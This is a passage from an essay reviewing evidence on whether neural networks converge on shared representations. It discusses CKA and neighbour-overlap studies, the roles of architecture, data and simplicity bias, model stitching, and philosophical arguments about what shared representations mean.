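If shared architecture makes networks similar, some of the similarity should be there before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for the same designs with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 5) was also lower for trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592, so chance inflating CKA is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out alike and that training makes them less similar.

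The result suggests that architecture accounts for part of the similarity between language models, but it doesn't show how much. An untrained transformer blends the vectors of the words it receives, so problems that share many words probably get similar representations whatever the weights are. Some of the 0.864 may therefore reflect the wording of the problems. Training could also replace this similarity with another kind, in which case the 0.612 would not be left over from it. Shared wording can't explain why a language model's representations resemble a vision model's, since a caption and a photograph have no words or pixels in common.

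Other studies found almost no similarity without training. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports near-zero scores for untrained networks on a measure that compares the displacements between representations. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, reduced each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for images of food, and scored each dimension by how often it recurred in the other models. Untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale. But the models they were compared with were mostly trained, so untrained networks could resemble each other and still score low.

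Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models became similar by representing reality correctly, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, they should be more alike on the problems they get right. This was the case in mathematics, where similarity was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. That fits the idea that demanding tasks narrow the choice of representations.

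### Shared data, shared architecture or shared simplicity

To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary one factor and hold the others fixed. Training one architecture on unrelated datasets would show how much similarity comes from the architecture, and training different architectures on the same data would show how much remains when the architecture differs. To test simplicity bias, the experimenter would keep the data and architecture fixed and vary the strength of the bias, as Mingard and colleagues did by changing the spread of the starting weights. If the bias causes convergence, networks with a stronger bias should learn more similar representations.

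Shi and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of pair comes close to a ranking by how much the models share. They measured how quickly neighbour overlap falls as the collection of images grows:

| Pair of models | Loss of overlap each time the collection doubles |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one language model with different seeds | 1% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | 33% |
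| Chance | 50% |

Models that share a design, an objective and a training set agree even on fine detail, while models that share only their subject matter agree on little more than broad categories. Several factors change at once in the table, so it can't show how much each one contributes to the agreement.

Evidence for the role of architecture is mixed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in simulated environments, such as one where an agent pushes a block. The networks had the same objective and predictor design, but each received its images through a different fixed vision model. Those with transformer-based vision models grew more alike during training, while the one with a convolutional vision model remained dissimilar. That network was also the worst planner in most environments, so its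 weaker performance may explain the difference. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architectural family predicted similarity better than training organisation or data source did. Mahner and colleagues studied far more models and found that neither architecture, objective, training data nor size explained which dimensions recur. The recurring dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the macaque visual cortex, which has a very different architecture from a transformer.

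Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more on common words, for which they have more data, than on rare ones. The pattern is roughly what we would expect if each model were estimating the same quantity from a limited sample. This counts against a large role for a shared simplicity prior, because a prior matters most where data are scarce, and models that closely followed the same prior should agree on rare words too. However, unequal samples and random seeds could hide such agreement.

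*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that small image networks with equal accuracy had different representations depending on their training history, and that the difference lasted through 50,000 updates. A strong bias towards one simplest representation should have erased the difference, although longer training might still erase it.

Simplicity bias could also raise the similarity scores without making models share many of the features they use. According to *Representation biases* (2025), convergence may mean only that the easiest features dominate every system's representations, whether or not they matter most to its computations. Consistent with this, Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models correlated at 0.75 in how they ranked pairs of images by distance when only the three strongest directions of variation in each model were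 kept. Adding the remaining directions lowered the correlation to 0.55, even though those directions carried consistent structure within each model.

Shi and colleagues' autoencoders are the only networks here in which experimenters turned a simplicity pressure on and off and saw agreement change. The effect was less clear in larger image networks. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. Koepke and colleagues, Mahner and colleagues, and Gröger and colleagues all compared models that were already trained, so they could not vary the bias.

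### Similar representations and shared ontologies

Even perfect similarity would leave premise 4 in doubt. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it. The state could represent dogs and misrepresent the horse, or it could correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". We can't tell which from the correlation between the state and the animals. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't help, because the same question arises there.

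In the two-lamp example, if Alice's and Bob's models were each a network with one internal unit, Alice's unit would track the hidden switch and Bob's would track the left lamp. The two units would always have the same value, so CKA and neighbour overlap would both be exactly 1, even though only Alice believes in a switch.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates four claims that the Platonic hypothesis combines: that representations share a structure, that they increasingly do so, that the structure is accurate, and that it is the fundamental structure of reality. Similarity scores are evidence for the first two claims but are not enough to establish the last two.

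A defender can reply by dropping the metaphysical claim and adopting a more modest reading, which Landau and Keren allow, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. The defender can then say what a state represents based on how the system uses it. This follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a state gets its content from its role in successful behaviour, including learned behaviour. On this view, a state represents dogs if it helps a network fetch dogs and causes an error when the network fetches a horse.

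Experimenters can test whether networks use the representations they share. In *model stitching*, they connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. Li and colleagues did this with their world models and found that several pairs could still plan well, so the later layers could use what the other network's early layers produced. Usama and Chang found that language models shared information they hardly used. A simple classifier that predicted from one model's activations whether that model's answer was correct also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy against 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. But removing this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

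Stitching would not expose the disagreement between Alice and Bob, because their units predict the lamps equally well. To expose it, an experimenter would have to compare the two models' predictions of what happens when someone cuts the wire to the left lamp.
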